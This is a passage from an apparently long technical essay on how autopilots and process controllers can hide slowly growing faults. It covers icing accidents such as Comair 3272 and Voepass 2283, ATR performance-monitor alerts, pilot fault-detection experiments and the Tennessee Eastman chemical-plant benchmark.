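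The FAA had not made hand-flying a general rule by 2009, when AIN reviewed the dispute, but its advisory circular on icing also warned that the autopilot could mask the effects of ice. It suggested that pilots "may consider" disengaging the autopilot from time to time or, if they were too busy, watching it closely for abnormal trim or attitude. This left the decision to the crew, and the crew of flight 3272 had little reason to think they needed to check.

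The Board's emphasis on autopilot use in icing also varied. AIN points out that the Board's list of most-wanted safety improvements had a section on icing but did not include hand-flying. The Board did not treat the autopilot as a significant factor in its report on a business jet that crashed in icing conditions at Pueblo, Colorado, in 2005. It mentioned only that the pilots had missed the falling airspeed.

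### Alarms and periodic checks instead

Regulators instead dealt with individual aircraft types, and mostly required equipment rather than hand-flying. The FAA required the Mitsubishi MU-2, a small turboprop, to have a system that disconnects the autopilot before it can trim the aircraft into a stall. It required the EMB-120 to have an ice detector and a low-speed alarm for icing conditions.

The EMB-120 had another serious upset in March 2001. As ice slowed a Comair aircraft cruising at 17,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida, the autopilot kept trimming the nose up until it suddenly disconnected. The pilots regained control at 10,000 feet, and the tail was badly damaged. According to the FAA, Brazil's regulator banned use of the EMB-120's autopilot in icing conditions that year, but later lifted the ban for aircraft with a low-speed alarm.

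Replacing the ban with an alarm makes sense for this kind of failure. An autopilot that holds altitude without controlling power lets the speed fall, so a low-speed alarm can warn the crew before the autopilot reaches its limit. An alarm set at 160 knots, Embraer's recommended minimum in ice, would have sounded on flight 3272 more than 15 seconds before the autopilot disengaged. That is slightly more notice than a pilot flying by hand would have had from the force on the wheel. The alarm would also have warned the crew that 150 knots was too slow with the flaps up, although pilots following a controller's instruction to slow down might dismiss it.

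The Board's more recent advice to pilots is much milder than its 1998 recommendation. The NTSB's *Flying in Icing Conditions*, Safety Alert SA-097, warns that continuous use of the autopilot can keep pilots from noticing the changes in trim and control forces that indicate ice. But on autopilot use, it tells pilots only to follow their checklists and manuals, which "might call for periodically disconnecting" the autopilot.

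One of the alert's examples is a Cessna 208B, a single-engine turboprop, that rolled sharply right and spiralled down near Fairbanks, Alaska, before the pilot recovered. The manual required him to disconnect the autopilot every ten minutes in ice to check whether the aircraft was out of trim, but the autopilot's data showed that he had not. He had also let the speed fall below 100 knots, although the minimum in ice was 130. The NTSB thought he would likely have kept control if he had followed both instructions, so it is unclear from this case how much the checks alone would have helped.

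Periodic checks are a compromise between hand-flying and leaving the autopilot on. They take little effort and limit how long a correction can build up unnoticed, but they work only if the fault grows slowly compared with the interval between checks. The Comair aircraft crashed less than seven minutes after the pilots turned on the propeller and windscreen heating, so a ten-minute timer started at that point would not have prompted a check before the crash.

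## Warnings that show how hard the autopilot is working, and crews who did not act on them

A device that monitors the aircraft continuously leaves no ten-minute gap in which a fault can grow. Unlike a hand-flying rule, it lets busy pilots keep the autopilot on, and it comes closer to the continual feedback that Norman wanted. Regulators and manufacturers introduced several such devices after the icing accidents of the 1990s. The most useful evidence about them comes from the ATR 72, the type that crashed at Roselawn. Several crews have lost control of an ATR 72 after a monitor warned them that ice was slowing it down.

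### An autopilot that switches itself off early

The crudest of these devices is the autopilot disconnect on the Mitsubishi MU-2. A directive by the FAA (1996) explained that, in ice, the MU-2 could stall with little or no shaking beforehand and no artificial warning through the control column. The autopilot could mask the loss of speed before the stall, and a stall on autopilot could lead to a spin or a near-vertical spiral from which the pilot might not recover.

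A further FAA directive in May 2000 required a monitor for the deicing system, an alert for moving trim and the automatic disconnect. Trim is a setting that holds a control surface in place so that nobody has to keep applying force. As ice slows the aircraft, an autopilot holding altitude keeps trimming the nose higher, so moving trim is a sign that the correction is growing. AIN explains that the disconnect makes the pilot take control while there is still time to prevent a stall. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA (2001), also required the trim alert and the disconnect, to reduce the risk of speed falling undetected.

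Disconnecting early makes the handover gentler. If the controller in the worked example switched off at half its authority, the deviation would take about 7 seconds to reach 18, compared with 3.6 seconds after a disconnection at the limit. A pilot also cannot overlook an autopilot that has stopped flying. But the pilot loses the autopilot's help while it could still have compensated for the fault, possibly at a busy moment.

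### The US rule for airliners

The main US requirement for airliners is the FAA's autopilot certification rule, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, which limits how sharply the flight path may change when the autopilot disengages. The change must be no more than minor in normal conditions, but it can be as large as a "significant transient" (the rule's term) in rare conditions or after a failure. These limits reduce the harm that a built-up correction can do at disengagement, but they don't give pilots earlier notice of the correction.

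The rule took its present form after criticism from the NTSB and a team of human-factors specialists. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operations* (2001), a policy statement, acknowledged the problems they had raised, including unexpected manoeuvres and flight manuals that gave too little detail about the autopilot's limitations. The FAA asked an advisory committee to propose changes to the rule and its 1968 advisory circular. The current circular, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to comply.

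The FAA made the changes to incorporate the requirements of SKYbrary's *SE032*, a set of recommendations for autopilot design. *SE032* says that an autopilot should include low-speed protection, should not disconnect while it is properly correcting a deviation, and should alert the crew if the aircraft's response differs significantly from what the autopilot has been commanded to do.

An alert for a mismatch between response and command is useful, but it monitors the response (x in the worked example) and not the control input (u), so it comes late when the automation is masking a fault. On China Airlines 006, such an alert could have sounded only after the autopilot reached its limit, though the captain would still have had most of a minute before he disconnected the autopilot. On Comair 3272, it would have given the crew nine seconds at most.

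### ATR's performance monitor

The monitor on the ATR 42 and 72 checks for the fault itself by comparing the aircraft's actual drag with the drag calculated for its present weight. In the worked example's terms, it estimates the disturbance d, whereas the thrust-split monitor on the 737 responded to spoiler movement, which was part of the correction u.

The monitor also checks airspeed, partly against a minimum speed for flying in ice. Before take-off, pilots work out this minimum from the aircraft's weight and mark it on the airspeed indicator with a red pointer. CENIPA, Brazil's air accident investigator, gives the cruise thresholds and the required responses as they stood in 2024.

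| Message | Light and sound | Trigger in cruise | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUISE SPEED LOW | Blue light, no sound | Drag 10% above the calculated value and speed 10 knots below it | Monitor the ice and the airspeed |
| DEGRADED PERF | Steady amber light, one chime | Drag 22% above and speed 20 knots below, or 28% and 15 knots | Stay at least 10 knots above the icing minimum and try for 30; if that is impossible, disengage the autopilot and limit the bank to 15° |
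| INCREASE SPEED | Flashing amber light, one chime | Drag 22% above and speed less than 10 knots above the icing minimum | Accelerate at once to 30 knots above the minimum, then follow the severe-icing checklist |

The severe-icing checklist requires maximum continuous power and a descent. The pilots must also grip the control column firmly and then disengage the autopilot.

France's aviation authority recommended the monitor in 2005, and the European regulator made it compulsory on all ATR 42s and 72s in 2009. The French authority had found that in earlier icing incidents crews did not always follow the severe-icing procedure. Some had not recognised how bad the conditions were, and a monitor can help such crews. It is much less useful to the others, who had deliberately carried on. In every case the authority reviewed, following the procedure would have kept the flight safe.

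### G-COBO: a crew that noticed the alerts

On 21 December 2016 an ATR 72 registered G-COBO left Guernsey for Manchester with 65 people aboard. According to the UK's air accident investigator, the AAIB (2017), the pilots had seen ice in the forecast and were expecting it, and they turned on the anti-icing and deicing systems during the climb. They also reviewed the severe-icing actions they were supposed to know by heart, but not the notes on how to recognise severe icing. Those notes listed an unexpected drop in speed or rate of climb as one of the signs.

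The autopilot was holding a climb speed of 170 knots, and the minimum speed for icing conditions was 165. At about 11,000 feet the DEGRADED PERF and INCREASE SPEED messages came on. The commander looked at the ice, mentioned the checklist and raised the target speed to 175 knots, but did not carry out the rest of it. The climb rate fell from 420 feet a minute to about 25, and the caution went out. He knew the checklist required 175 knots, but because the aircraft was now flying level he thought it was safe to go back to 165.

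About a minute later, INCREASE SPEED came on again. The commander remarked that they were picking up "quite a bit of ice actually". He selected 175 knots again, the aircraft sank almost to 12,000 feet, and he returned to 165 to resume the climb.

The aircraft could not reach its planned altitude of 17,000 feet, so the crew asked to level off at 13,000 and accelerate. The controller agreed and gave them a new route that needed a turn of only about 10 degrees. But the autopilot mode they used to follow the route allowed up to 27 degrees of bank, for which the minimum speed in ice was 175 knots. As the aircraft levelled off and began to turn, it rolled 32 degrees to the left and the autopilot disengaged. It then rolled 38 degrees right and 73 degrees left. The commander regained control about 1,000 feet lower, and nobody was hurt.

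Better feedback might not have helped, since the crew noticed the messages, talked about the ice and twice briefly responded correctly. The AAIB concluded that they were concentrating on climbing out of the cloud. Slowing down gave them a better rate of climb, while following the checklist would have kept them in the ice longer. A later weather analysis put the cloud tops at about 19,000 feet, so they would still have been in cloud at their planned altitude.

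The crew also had some reason to distrust the monitor. According to an entry in the aircraft's technical log from the previous day, the monitor had been giving spurious information. Engineers had found nothing wrong with it, but crews had made four other reports of cautions they believed to be spurious. The AAIB thought this might have led the commander to partly disregard the messages. The airline's initial ATR 72 course also did not cover the monitor, and the simulator it mainly used did not have one.

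The INCREASE SPEED caution depends partly on airspeed, so a few extra knots could cancel it while ice was still on the wings, which may have added to the problem. Going back to 165 knots removed the extra speed that had cancelled the caution.

The crew had also left the autopilot on, although the checklists required them to disconnect it. The AAIB pointed out that this kept them from feeling any change in the handling that might have warned them of the upset. Alerts and hand-flying were not really alternative remedies on this aircraft, because the correct response to the alert included flying by hand.

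Another crew made a similar choice nine months later. A Swiftair ATR 72 stalled while climbing in icing conditions on its way from Alicante to Madrid, and the pilots recovered. Spanish investigators, quoted in Aerossurance's *ATR72 Cognitive Bias Leads to Control Problems*, found that the pilots thought they would soon be above the cloud and had "ignored the cautions". In both cases the pilots had a plan that seemed likely to solve the problem within minutes.

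After the G-COBO incident, the airline told its pilots not to trade speed for rate of climb and added the incident to its simulator training. ATR shortened the list of severe-icing actions that pilots had to memorise and added a descent to the procedure.

### Voepass 2283: ten alerts in under an hour

On 9 August 2024 an ATR 72 operated by the Brazilian airline Voepass crashed at Vinhedo, near São Paulo, killing all 62 people aboard. CENIPA published its final report on 23 July 2026. The monitor gave ten alerts on this flight, and the investigators found no sign that the crew recognised any of them.

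The aircraft was flying from Cascavel to São Paulo's Guarulhos airport, and the crew's paperwork included a forecast of severe icing in the region. During the climb, the system that inflates the deicing boots failed, as it had on the three previous flights. None of the crews had written the fault in the technical log. The first officer said they would have to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid ice. The captain made no reply on the recording, and the aircraft levelled off at 17,000 feet.

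| Time before the stall warning | Message | Airspeed | Drag above calculated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 min | First CRUISE SPEED LOW | 194 knots | 13% |
| 2 min 28 s | Eighth CRUISE SPEED LOW | 191 knots | 16.5% |
| 1 min 42 s | DEGRADED PERF | 185 knots | 27% |
| 13 s | INCREASE SPEED | 171 knots | 44% |

The performance monitor worked well. Five of the blue advisories came during a period of about 41 minutes when the aircraft's electronic ice detector registered no ice. That detector melts the ice off its own probe after each detection, so it can miss ice that builds up slowly. The performance monitor still detected the loss of speed and the extra drag.

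As on Comair 3272, the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude as the aircraft slowed. The engine settings did not change, so the falling airspeed was the main sign of trouble on the ordinary instruments.

When the DEGRADED PERF alert came on, the first officer was telling the controller that they were ready to descend. The controller had kept them at 17,000 feet because of traffic below. Thirty-six seconds later the first officer mentioned "quite a lot of ice" and switched the deicing boots back on, and the captain said the boots were not working. The crew then read the checklist for a normal descent.

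The controller then cleared the crew to turn right. INCREASE SPEED came on during the turn, and four seconds later the crew turned the boots off. Just before the stall warning they increased power, their first action to counter the loss of performance.

The stall warning made the autopilot disengage. The ailerons returned towards neutral and the aircraft rolled left at about 40 degrees a second, which stalled the left wing. The trim stayed at the nose-up setting the autopilot had left. Both pilots pulled back on their control columns when they should have pushed. The aircraft entered a flat spin and hit the ground after five turns.

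### Why the Voepass crew did not react

According to CENIPA, the pilots mistook the last alert for something else. The same amber caution light and single chime accompanied ice detections, deicing faults and the two more serious messages from the performance monitor. They came on about ten times during the flight, eight of them for ice or for the deicing system that the crew already knew was broken. Four seconds after INCREASE SPEED, the crew switched the boots off, which fits this explanation well because it was a sensible response to another deicing fault.

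The investigators also blamed distraction and complacency. The pilots spent much of the flight talking about the captain's personal problems, and in the last few minutes they were busy with radio calls and preparations for landing.

Complacency was a nearly circular explanation for Sriwijaya Air 182, but here CENIPA had separate evidence of it. It examined 15,365 of the airline's flights and found that 8.5 per cent (about one in twelve) had the blue CRUISE SPEED LOW advisory, 1.8 per cent had a DEGRADED PERF alert, and 0.6 per cent (roughly 90 flights) had the most urgent alert, INCREASE SPEED. These rates were higher than those of five other ATR 72 operators. Other crews had also failed to take the required action.

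Most of these alerts were probably correct. CENIPA found that the airline often cruised at altitudes where its aircraft could not reach the expected speed. The aircraft were therefore already slow when they levelled off, and a small rise in drag was enough to trigger the advisory. Pilots seem to have learned to ignore a correct message because they normally flew this slowly and nothing bad usually followed.

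The same crew had responded better that morning on the flight to Cascavel, when DEGRADED PERF and INCREASE SPEED came on together near 16,000 feet. The pilots asked to descend because of icing, and the alerts stopped about two and a half minutes after they began. The crew could therefore recognise an icing problem and deal with it, at least when a descent was available. On the accident flight they could have declared an emergency, but they accepted the instruction to wait. The morning's successful recovery may also have made the next alerts seem less serious.

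The day after the report came out, ATR (2026) responded that the accident showed the importance of training and of following maintenance and operating procedures. This is fair, since the crew should not have been flying in known icing with broken boots. But CENIPA also considered that the design of the alerts might have contributed. The INCREASE SPEED alert required an immediate response from memory, but ATR had classed it as a caution. CENIPA asked the European regulator to consider making it a warning, with a flashing red light and a repeating chime. This would make it much harder to confuse with a deicing fault, though it would not give the crew more time to respond.

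### Where to set the threshold

On the Voepass flight, the blue advisory came 56 minutes before the stall warning, but it was so common at this airline that it no longer meant much. INCREASE SPEED was rarer and more urgent, but it left the crew only 13 seconds to identify the message and accelerate an iced aircraft by 24 knots. DEGRADED PERF came 1 minute and 42 seconds before the stall warning, which was probably enough time for a crew that immediately added power and descended.

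Raising the speed threshold for an alert gives crews more time to act but can also make the alert sound more often. The aircraft was losing about 10 knots a minute, so if INCREASE SPEED had triggered at 20 knots above the icing minimum instead of 10, it would have sounded about a minute earlier. But on three of the four flights CENIPA describes by other aircraft in the airline's fleet, the aircraft cruised at about that higher threshold or below it. The alert would then have depended on drag alone, and crews might have heard it far more often.

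Grading the alerts can avoid this choice only if the stages arrive in order. An aircraft that is cruising too slowly can already meet the speed conditions for both amber messages. A rise in drag then triggers them together, as it did on the crew's previous flight, so the earlier stage gives no extra notice.

A fixed margin also gives less protection in a turn, because a banked wing has to produce more lift to hold altitude and so stalls at a higher speed. G-COBO and the Voepass aircraft both departed from controlled flight in turns that the autopilot could fly at up to 27 degrees of bank. For this reason, CENIPA also recommended reviewing how crews use the mode that limits bank to 15 degrees.

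For its two lower alerts, ATR's newer software measures how far the aircraft's speed is above the icing minimum. This is closer to a measure of remaining margin than the original version's comparison with a theoretical cruising speed. The two alerts also stay on for 60 seconds after their conditions end, so that they flicker less and the crew has time to act. The new software, which the European regulator had certified by the time the report came out, also monitors the whole flight. In September 2023 the same Voepass aircraft had lost about 20 knots to what was probably ice, with drag 40 per cent above normal, but the aircraft's monitor gave no alert because the crew had not turned on the anti-icing system.

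When ATR's engineers replayed the accident flight with the new software, it produced fewer blue advisories and an additional DEGRADED PERF alert about 27 minutes before the one the crew received. The crew would have had almost half an hour before the stall warning, enough time to change altitude without declaring an emergency. The engineers replayed only the accident flight, so the result does not show how often the new alert would sound on ordinary flights or whether crews would come to ignore it too.

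## Experiments on whether people notice slow faults better when flying or when watching

In its finding on Comair 3272, the NTSB assumed that pilots notice a growing fault sooner when they fly by hand. Researchers have tested ideas like this since the 1960s, with conflicting results. In most of their experiments, no automation was correcting the fault, so the results show more about how well people monitor a machine than about how automation masks faults.

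### Steering a cursor or watching an autopilot steer it

The best-known experiments come from the University of Illinois. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, had five student pilots use a hand control to keep a cursor on a moving target while disturbances pushed the cursor around. In other trials the students only watched while a simulated autopilot steered about as well as they did. From time to time the control abruptly switched from mainly setting the cursor's speed to mainly setting its acceleration, which made the cursor harder to steer. The students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change, and after six seconds the system returned to normal.

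The students responded considerably faster when steering than when watching, but they caught fewer of the changes. With no other task to do, they detected an average of 48 per cent while steering and 69 per cent while watching. They also gave slightly more false alarms while watching, and after allowing for these, Wickens and Kessel judged the students only slightly less accurate when steering.

In a later experiment, Kessel and Wickens (1982, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*) assigned eighteen people to separate groups for steering and watching. Those who steered detected faults both faster and more accurately, and their advantage was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment. An earlier account of the experiment, Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model*, suggests that people who do both tasks pay too much attention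 to the screen when they steer, because the screen is all they have when they watch.

These experiments did not involve masking. The changes were sudden and the autopilot did not adapt to them, so the cursor strayed further from the target when the autopilot was steering than when a student was, whereas a masking autopilot would have kept it on the target.

### What the hands contribute

Wickens and Kessel attributed the faster responses to proprioception, the body's sense of its own position, movement and effort. After a change, the students moved the control faster to keep the cursor on target, and they tended to respond sooner when they moved it faster. The steering students' detections accumulated quickly for a little over a second and then more slowly. The researchers thought the students soon forgot how the control had felt before the change, while their corrections reduced the error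 on the screen.

The force on the hand may matter less than the hand's movement. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews this research and describes a test in which Kessel and Wickens compared a control that resisted with 520 grams of force to one that did not resist. Contrary to what they expected, people detected changes equally well with both. But 520 grams is very light compared with the 43 pounds of force on the Comair control wheel.

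The 1982 experiment also tested whether practice at one task helped with the other. People who had spent three days steering were better at watching than people new to the experiment. Those who had spent the three days watching were no better at watching than newcomers, and their practice helped them little when they started steering. Each group had only six people, but the result supports Bainbridge's worry about fading manual skills. A pilot who rarely flies by hand may also get worse at monitoring the autopilot.

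### When watching works better

Other experiments initially found an even larger advantage for people in control. Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, compared three groups on a simple tracking task. According to the summary in Van den Eijkel (2023), *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, people in control noticed a sudden change in about one second, and people who only watched took three to five times as long. The third group watched a recording while moving a control that did nothing, believing that they were steering, and took about 50 per cent longer than the people in control.

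The third group's result suggests that being active helps even without real feedback. But in a second version, each person did all three tasks, and the screen switched to a recording two seconds before the change. Participants were then about as slow when deceived as when watching. The two versions gave different results on how much activity helps by itself, which is the central question in the out-of-the-loop dispute.

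The advantage reversed when professional pilots flew instrument approaches in a simulator. They flew the whole approach by hand, left it all to the autopilot, or controlled only pitch or only the left-right direction. In some approaches, a fault slowly steered the aircraft off course, by about 1.25 degrees to one side after 100 seconds or 0.35 degrees vertically after 30 seconds. Pilots noticed the fault sooner when the autopilot was controlling the affected direction. They sometimes missed it, but only when they were controlling that direction themselves.

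Workload is part of the explanation. Ephrath and Curry (1977) found in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings* that pilots' workload was lowest when they monitored a fully automatic approach and highest when they were actively flying. A pilot busy following one instrument has less time to compare it with the others.

But workload cannot explain the whole reversal. Wickens and Kessel added a second steering task for the other hand, which made detection worse, but people in control were still faster than those watching. According to Gawron, detection times in the landing study did not simply rise with workload either, and Ephrath and Curry concluded that the pilot's role had a separate effect.

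The type of fault probably matters more. In the Illinois experiments, the fault changed how the cursor responded, so people had to steer differently. In the landing study, the pilots followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and the fault made its commands slightly wrong. The aircraft handled normally, so pilots who followed the display had nothing unusual to feel. Wickens and Kessel made this point about Ephrath's earlier results.

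Gawron quotes a rule from Rouse (1981) that fits both sets of results. Being in control helps people notice a fault if the task gives direct clues to it and leaves them enough attention to use those clues; otherwise it only adds work. By this rule, hand-flying should have helped the Comair crew, because the fault changed the force needed on the control wheel. Hand-flying would help much less with detecting a wrong instrument reading.

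The type of extra work also affects how well people detect faults. In another Illinois experiment that Gawron describes, mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting faults when they were watching, and a second steering task made them worse when they were steering. Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, therefore warn that automation may shift the load from a person's hands to their perception and thinking without reducing it. For example, if a pilot uses the autopilot to free time for a checklist, the checklist may take up attention needed for monitoring.

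### Slow drifts and sudden failures

Pilots also take longer to notice gradual faults in the autopilot itself. Gawron describes two simulator studies, one by Beringer with 29 pilots and one by Beringer and Harris with 24.

| Autopilot or instrument fault | Time to respond or recognise it |
|---|---|
| Aircraft rolls at 12 to 15 degrees a second | 1.1–4.9 s |
| Nose pitches down rapidly | 3.6–15.8 s |
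| Nose drifts at 0.2 degrees a second (first study) | 21–85 s |
| Attitude indicator drifts slowly | 13–263 s |

Some pilots delayed deliberately. Van den Eijkel reports that seven pilots in this research described a "wait and see" strategy of flying through mild failures and disconnecting the autopilot only for severe ones. With the slow pitch drift, pilots who disconnected the autopilot immediately took an average of 17.7 seconds to respond, compared with 46 seconds for those who first overpowered it by hand. Three pilots never diagnosed the drift.

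Faults that cause no movement at first are even easier to miss. In a 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues, which Gawron also describes, the autopilot on a simulated final approach either stopped correcting or began to steer off course at a quarter of a degree a second. Pilots missed 39 of the 216 failures in which it stopped correcting, but only 5 of the 216 slow drifts. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice that it had stopped correcting and 7.2 seconds to notice a drift.

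These were silent failures or gradual errors, like the disengaged autothrottles on the A300. The aircraft's drift from its path was visible but hard to notice. If such a drift can go unnoticed for a minute, a slowly moving control wheel may be no easier to notice.

### Pilots watching an autopilot that hides a fault

Van den Eijkel found no earlier experiment in a full-motion simulator in which an autopilot hid a fault by working as intended. His own experiment, published as *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), tested this directly. Twenty professional pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller aircraft. Each pilot met two gradual faults, once by hand and once on autopilot, mixed with other flights to make the faults harder to predict. The researchers told the pilots that the purpose was to judge the simulator's realism.

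In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice gradually pushed the nose up and made the elevator (the tail surface that controls pitch) less effective. The autopilot held the nose down by moving the control column forward, and the column reached its limit after 92 seconds. Without any other action, the aircraft would then stall.

| Fault | Flown by | Median time to notice | Range | Noticed only at the stall |
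|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.5 s | 9–39 s | – |
| Engine failure | Hand | 21 s | 8–42 s | – |
| Icing | Autopilot | 79.5 s | 52–95 s | 8 of 20 |
| Icing | Hand | 74 s | 37–92 s | 2 of 20 |

Flying by hand made no difference to how well pilots noticed the engine failure. On autopilot, thirteen pilots first noticed a falling engine gauge and five first noticed the falling airspeed. The pilots had to set the throttles themselves even on autopilot, which may have kept them watching the speed. More than half had their hands on the control column, but none named its movement as the first clue. At the median detection time, the column would have turned only about 10 of its eventual 30 degrees.

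With ice, which produced no clear sign on the displays, hand-flying seemed to help pilots notice the problem sooner. The average advantage was only eight seconds and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.058). That average may understate the benefit, because the stall revealed the problem to everyone who had not yet noticed it and so limited detection times to about 92 seconds. The number of pilots who noticed only at the stall matters more for safety, but the researchers did not separately test whether hand-flying changed it.

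Together, the two scenarios give Norman some support. Pilots on autopilot noticed the fault as quickly as pilots flying by hand when a gauge revealed it, but many missed it when the main clue was the correction itself, even though the control column was moving in front of them.

Touching the column seemed to help in the icing scenario. Of the thirteen pilots who kept their hands on it while the autopilot flew, eleven noticed the problem before the stall, compared with one of the other seven. The median times were 69 and 92 seconds, respectively. Keeping hands on the column could be a useful compromise, because the pilot can feel what the autopilot is doing while it keeps working. However, the pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to hold the column.

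Resting a hand on the controls also works only if the autopilot moves them. Van den Eijkel and colleagues point out that newer aircraft are switching to electronic controls that stay still when the autopilot makes a correction. Pilots of such aircraft would lose the clue that twelve of the twenty pilots used to detect the ice while the autopilot was flying.

The experiment is the best direct evidence on masking, but the exact times may not apply to airliners. The pilots were using an unfamiliar cockpit that lacked a jet's alerts, and they were probably more watchful than on a routine flight. The faults also developed within about a minute and a half, whereas drag built up on Comair 3272 for several minutes.

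### Correcting a fault without noticing it

A person at the controls can also mask a fault. Two of the pilots flying by hand noticed the icing problem only when the aircraft began to stall. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think the two pilots had been pushing the nose down or adjusting the trim without realising that they were correcting more and more.

Wickens and Kessel had anticipated this problem. If a person adapts completely to a change, the display looks normal and the person can feel the change only through their hands. Earlier psychological research suggested that people are less sensitive to what they feel this way than to what they see, especially when the two conflict. Wickens and Kessel also mention anecdotal reports by McDonnell of people who adapted to a change without detecting it.

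This weakens the case for hand-flying but does not refute it. In the icing scenario, eighteen of the twenty pilots flying by hand noticed before the stall that repeated correction was needed, compared with twelve on autopilot. Some also made the problem easier to notice when they deliberately stopped trimming and took the pressure off the column to see what the aircraft would do, much like the crew in the fuel-leak incident.

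### Seeing ice without knowing what it has done

Pilots could notice that something was wrong without identifying the cause. Only six of the twenty suggested ice, and others suspected a jammed elevator, a trim fault or shifting cargo. On real flights, by contrast, crews often know about the ice but not how much it has reduced the aircraft's performance.

Green examined 234 icing accidents and incidents involving multi-engine aircraft in *A Review of Pilot Ability to Assess Inflight Icing Hazards*. The crew knew there was ice on the aircraft in 122 of them and clearly did not know in 15. The other 97 records were inconclusive. Of the 122 crews who knew, at least 48 had an accident or incident despite having turned on their ice protection. Another 16 had not turned it on, and the records for the remaining 58 do not show whether they had.

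Pilots cannot judge the effect of ice well by looking at it, because the effect depends on the ice's shape and position as well as its thickness. Part of the wing may also be more than 30 feet from the cockpit. Green argues that the effects can increase gradually and then suddenly become severe, at a point that pilots cannot identify by sight. In the terms of the worked example, a crew that sees ice knows there is a disturbance, but not how large it is or how much margin remains.

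Experience can make this judgement worse, because each safe flight through ice can make a pilot more confident about the next one, even if the ice forms in a worse place. Before a Northwest Airlines DC-3 crashed at Moorhead, Minnesota, in 1941, its captain saw ice building up but was not especially worried, because he had flown with what he considered heavier ice.

The review supports the distinction between seeing ice and knowing its effect, but it cannot show whether hand-flying helps, because Green did not sort the events by autopilot use and the sample leaves out flights on which crews judged the ice correctly and avoided trouble. Green also wrote for the Air Line Pilots Association, which had an interest in arguing that regulators expected too much of pilots. However, the icing tunnel tests after the Comair crash also support the distinction.

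Flying by hand may reveal little about a slow fault, as one pilot's account from February 2001 shows. Expecting ice, the pilot planned a faster approach, flew it by hand and spent about five minutes in icing conditions. The ice looked light to moderate from the cockpit, but after landing the pilot found bumpy, clear ice over the entire upper surface of the wing and halfway back along the underside. The pilot did not mention anything unusual in the handling, probably because the extra speed had kept the wing far enough from a stall that the pilot could feel little effect from the ice.

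## Chemical plants and power grids: normal readings close to the limit

Operators of chemical plants and power grids depend on their instruments, and automation can keep the readings normal while a fault persists or a limit gets closer. A pilot who distrusts the autopilot can switch it off and feel what the aircraft is doing, but plant and grid operators mostly cannot do the same, because too many controllers run at once for anyone to replace them by hand.

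### Warm water in a simulated plant

In 1993 Downs and Vogel, two engineers at the Eastman Chemical Company, published a computer simulation of a chemical plant so that researchers could compare control methods on it. The simulation, called the Tennessee Eastman process, is now a standard test for fault-detection software, used for example in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026). According to *SensorSCAN* (2022), the plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which turn four gases into two liquid products. Its data consist of 41 measurements and 11 quantities that the controllers can change, such as flows and valve openings.

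Fault 5 in the benchmark's list is a clear case of masking. Cold water runs through the condenser to turn gas into liquid. In fault 5, the incoming water suddenly becomes warmer and stays that way. It removes less heat, so the separator, the next vessel along, starts to warm up.

The controllers respond by sending more water through the condenser. *Base control for the Tennessee Eastman problem* (McAvoy and Ye) describes a control scheme with only two basic temperature loops, one on the condenser's cooling stream and one on the reactor's. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (Li, Zhao and Huang, 2018) uses the same benchmark. The flow of cooling water steps up, and after about ten hours the separator temperature is back to normal. The incoming water is still too warm, but the extra flow makes up for it.

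The control system masks Fault 5 without coming close to saturation. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) lists the condenser's cooling valve as normally about 18 per cent open, so it could pass more than five times its usual flow. The fault still uses up some of that margin, which leaves less for the next one.

### Alarms that stop too early

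*Fault detection in industrial processes using canonical variate analysis* (Russell, Chiang and Braatz, 2000) compares three statistical methods for finding faults. Each method learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when new data differ from it by more than a set amount. Principal component analysis learns which variables usually rise and fall together. A dynamic version also uses readings from a few moments earlier. Canonical variate analysis finds the combinations of past readings and control actions that best predict what the plant will do next.

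All three methods detected fault 5 when it began. But after about ten hours, once the control loops had brought the measurements back to normal, the statistics from the first two methods dropped below their alarm thresholds. A statistic from canonical variate analysis stayed above its threshold because it captured the changed setting of the cooling water. An operator who relied on either of the other methods could reasonably conclude that the fault had ended, so an alarm that stops by itself may be more misleading than one that never sounds.

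The benchmark's data include the cooling-water flow, but an alarm that combines all 52 readings can miss a change in one of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the readings vary independently and that a program adds up their squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. In normal operation the total averages 52, and the alarm has to be set at about 79 to limit false alarms to 1 per cent of the time. If the cooling flow then settles four standard deviations above its usual value, the average total rises only to 68. The combined alarm would usually stay silent, although the change would be obvious on a chart of that flow alone.

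A separate chart for every valve can also mislead, because valves move even when nothing is wrong. A cooling valve opens further in summer, when the cooling water is warmer, and when the plant produces more and needs more cooling. Someone has to know how much correction the current conditions should need, as with the turned control wheel on Sriwijaya Air 182.

### When a compensated fault looks like a normal change

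Li and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid unnecessary alarms. When operators deliberately change how a plant runs, many readings move to new levels, and conventional software may report a fault. Their method finds combinations of readings that change slowly, then tracks the level of each combination and how fast it is changing. After a normal change, the controllers settle around their new values and the speed of change returns to normal. In a real fault, they argue, the disturbance is too serious to compensate for, so the speed of change stays abnormal.

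This is a sensible way to cut false alarms, but it can treat a masked fault as harmless. Ten hours into fault 5, the controllers have compensated and the plant is steady at a new level, which is how Li and colleagues describe a harmless change. That description would fit whether the cooling valve was 25 or 95 per cent open. The software can correctly report that the controllers are compensating, but an operator also needs to know how much longer they can do so.

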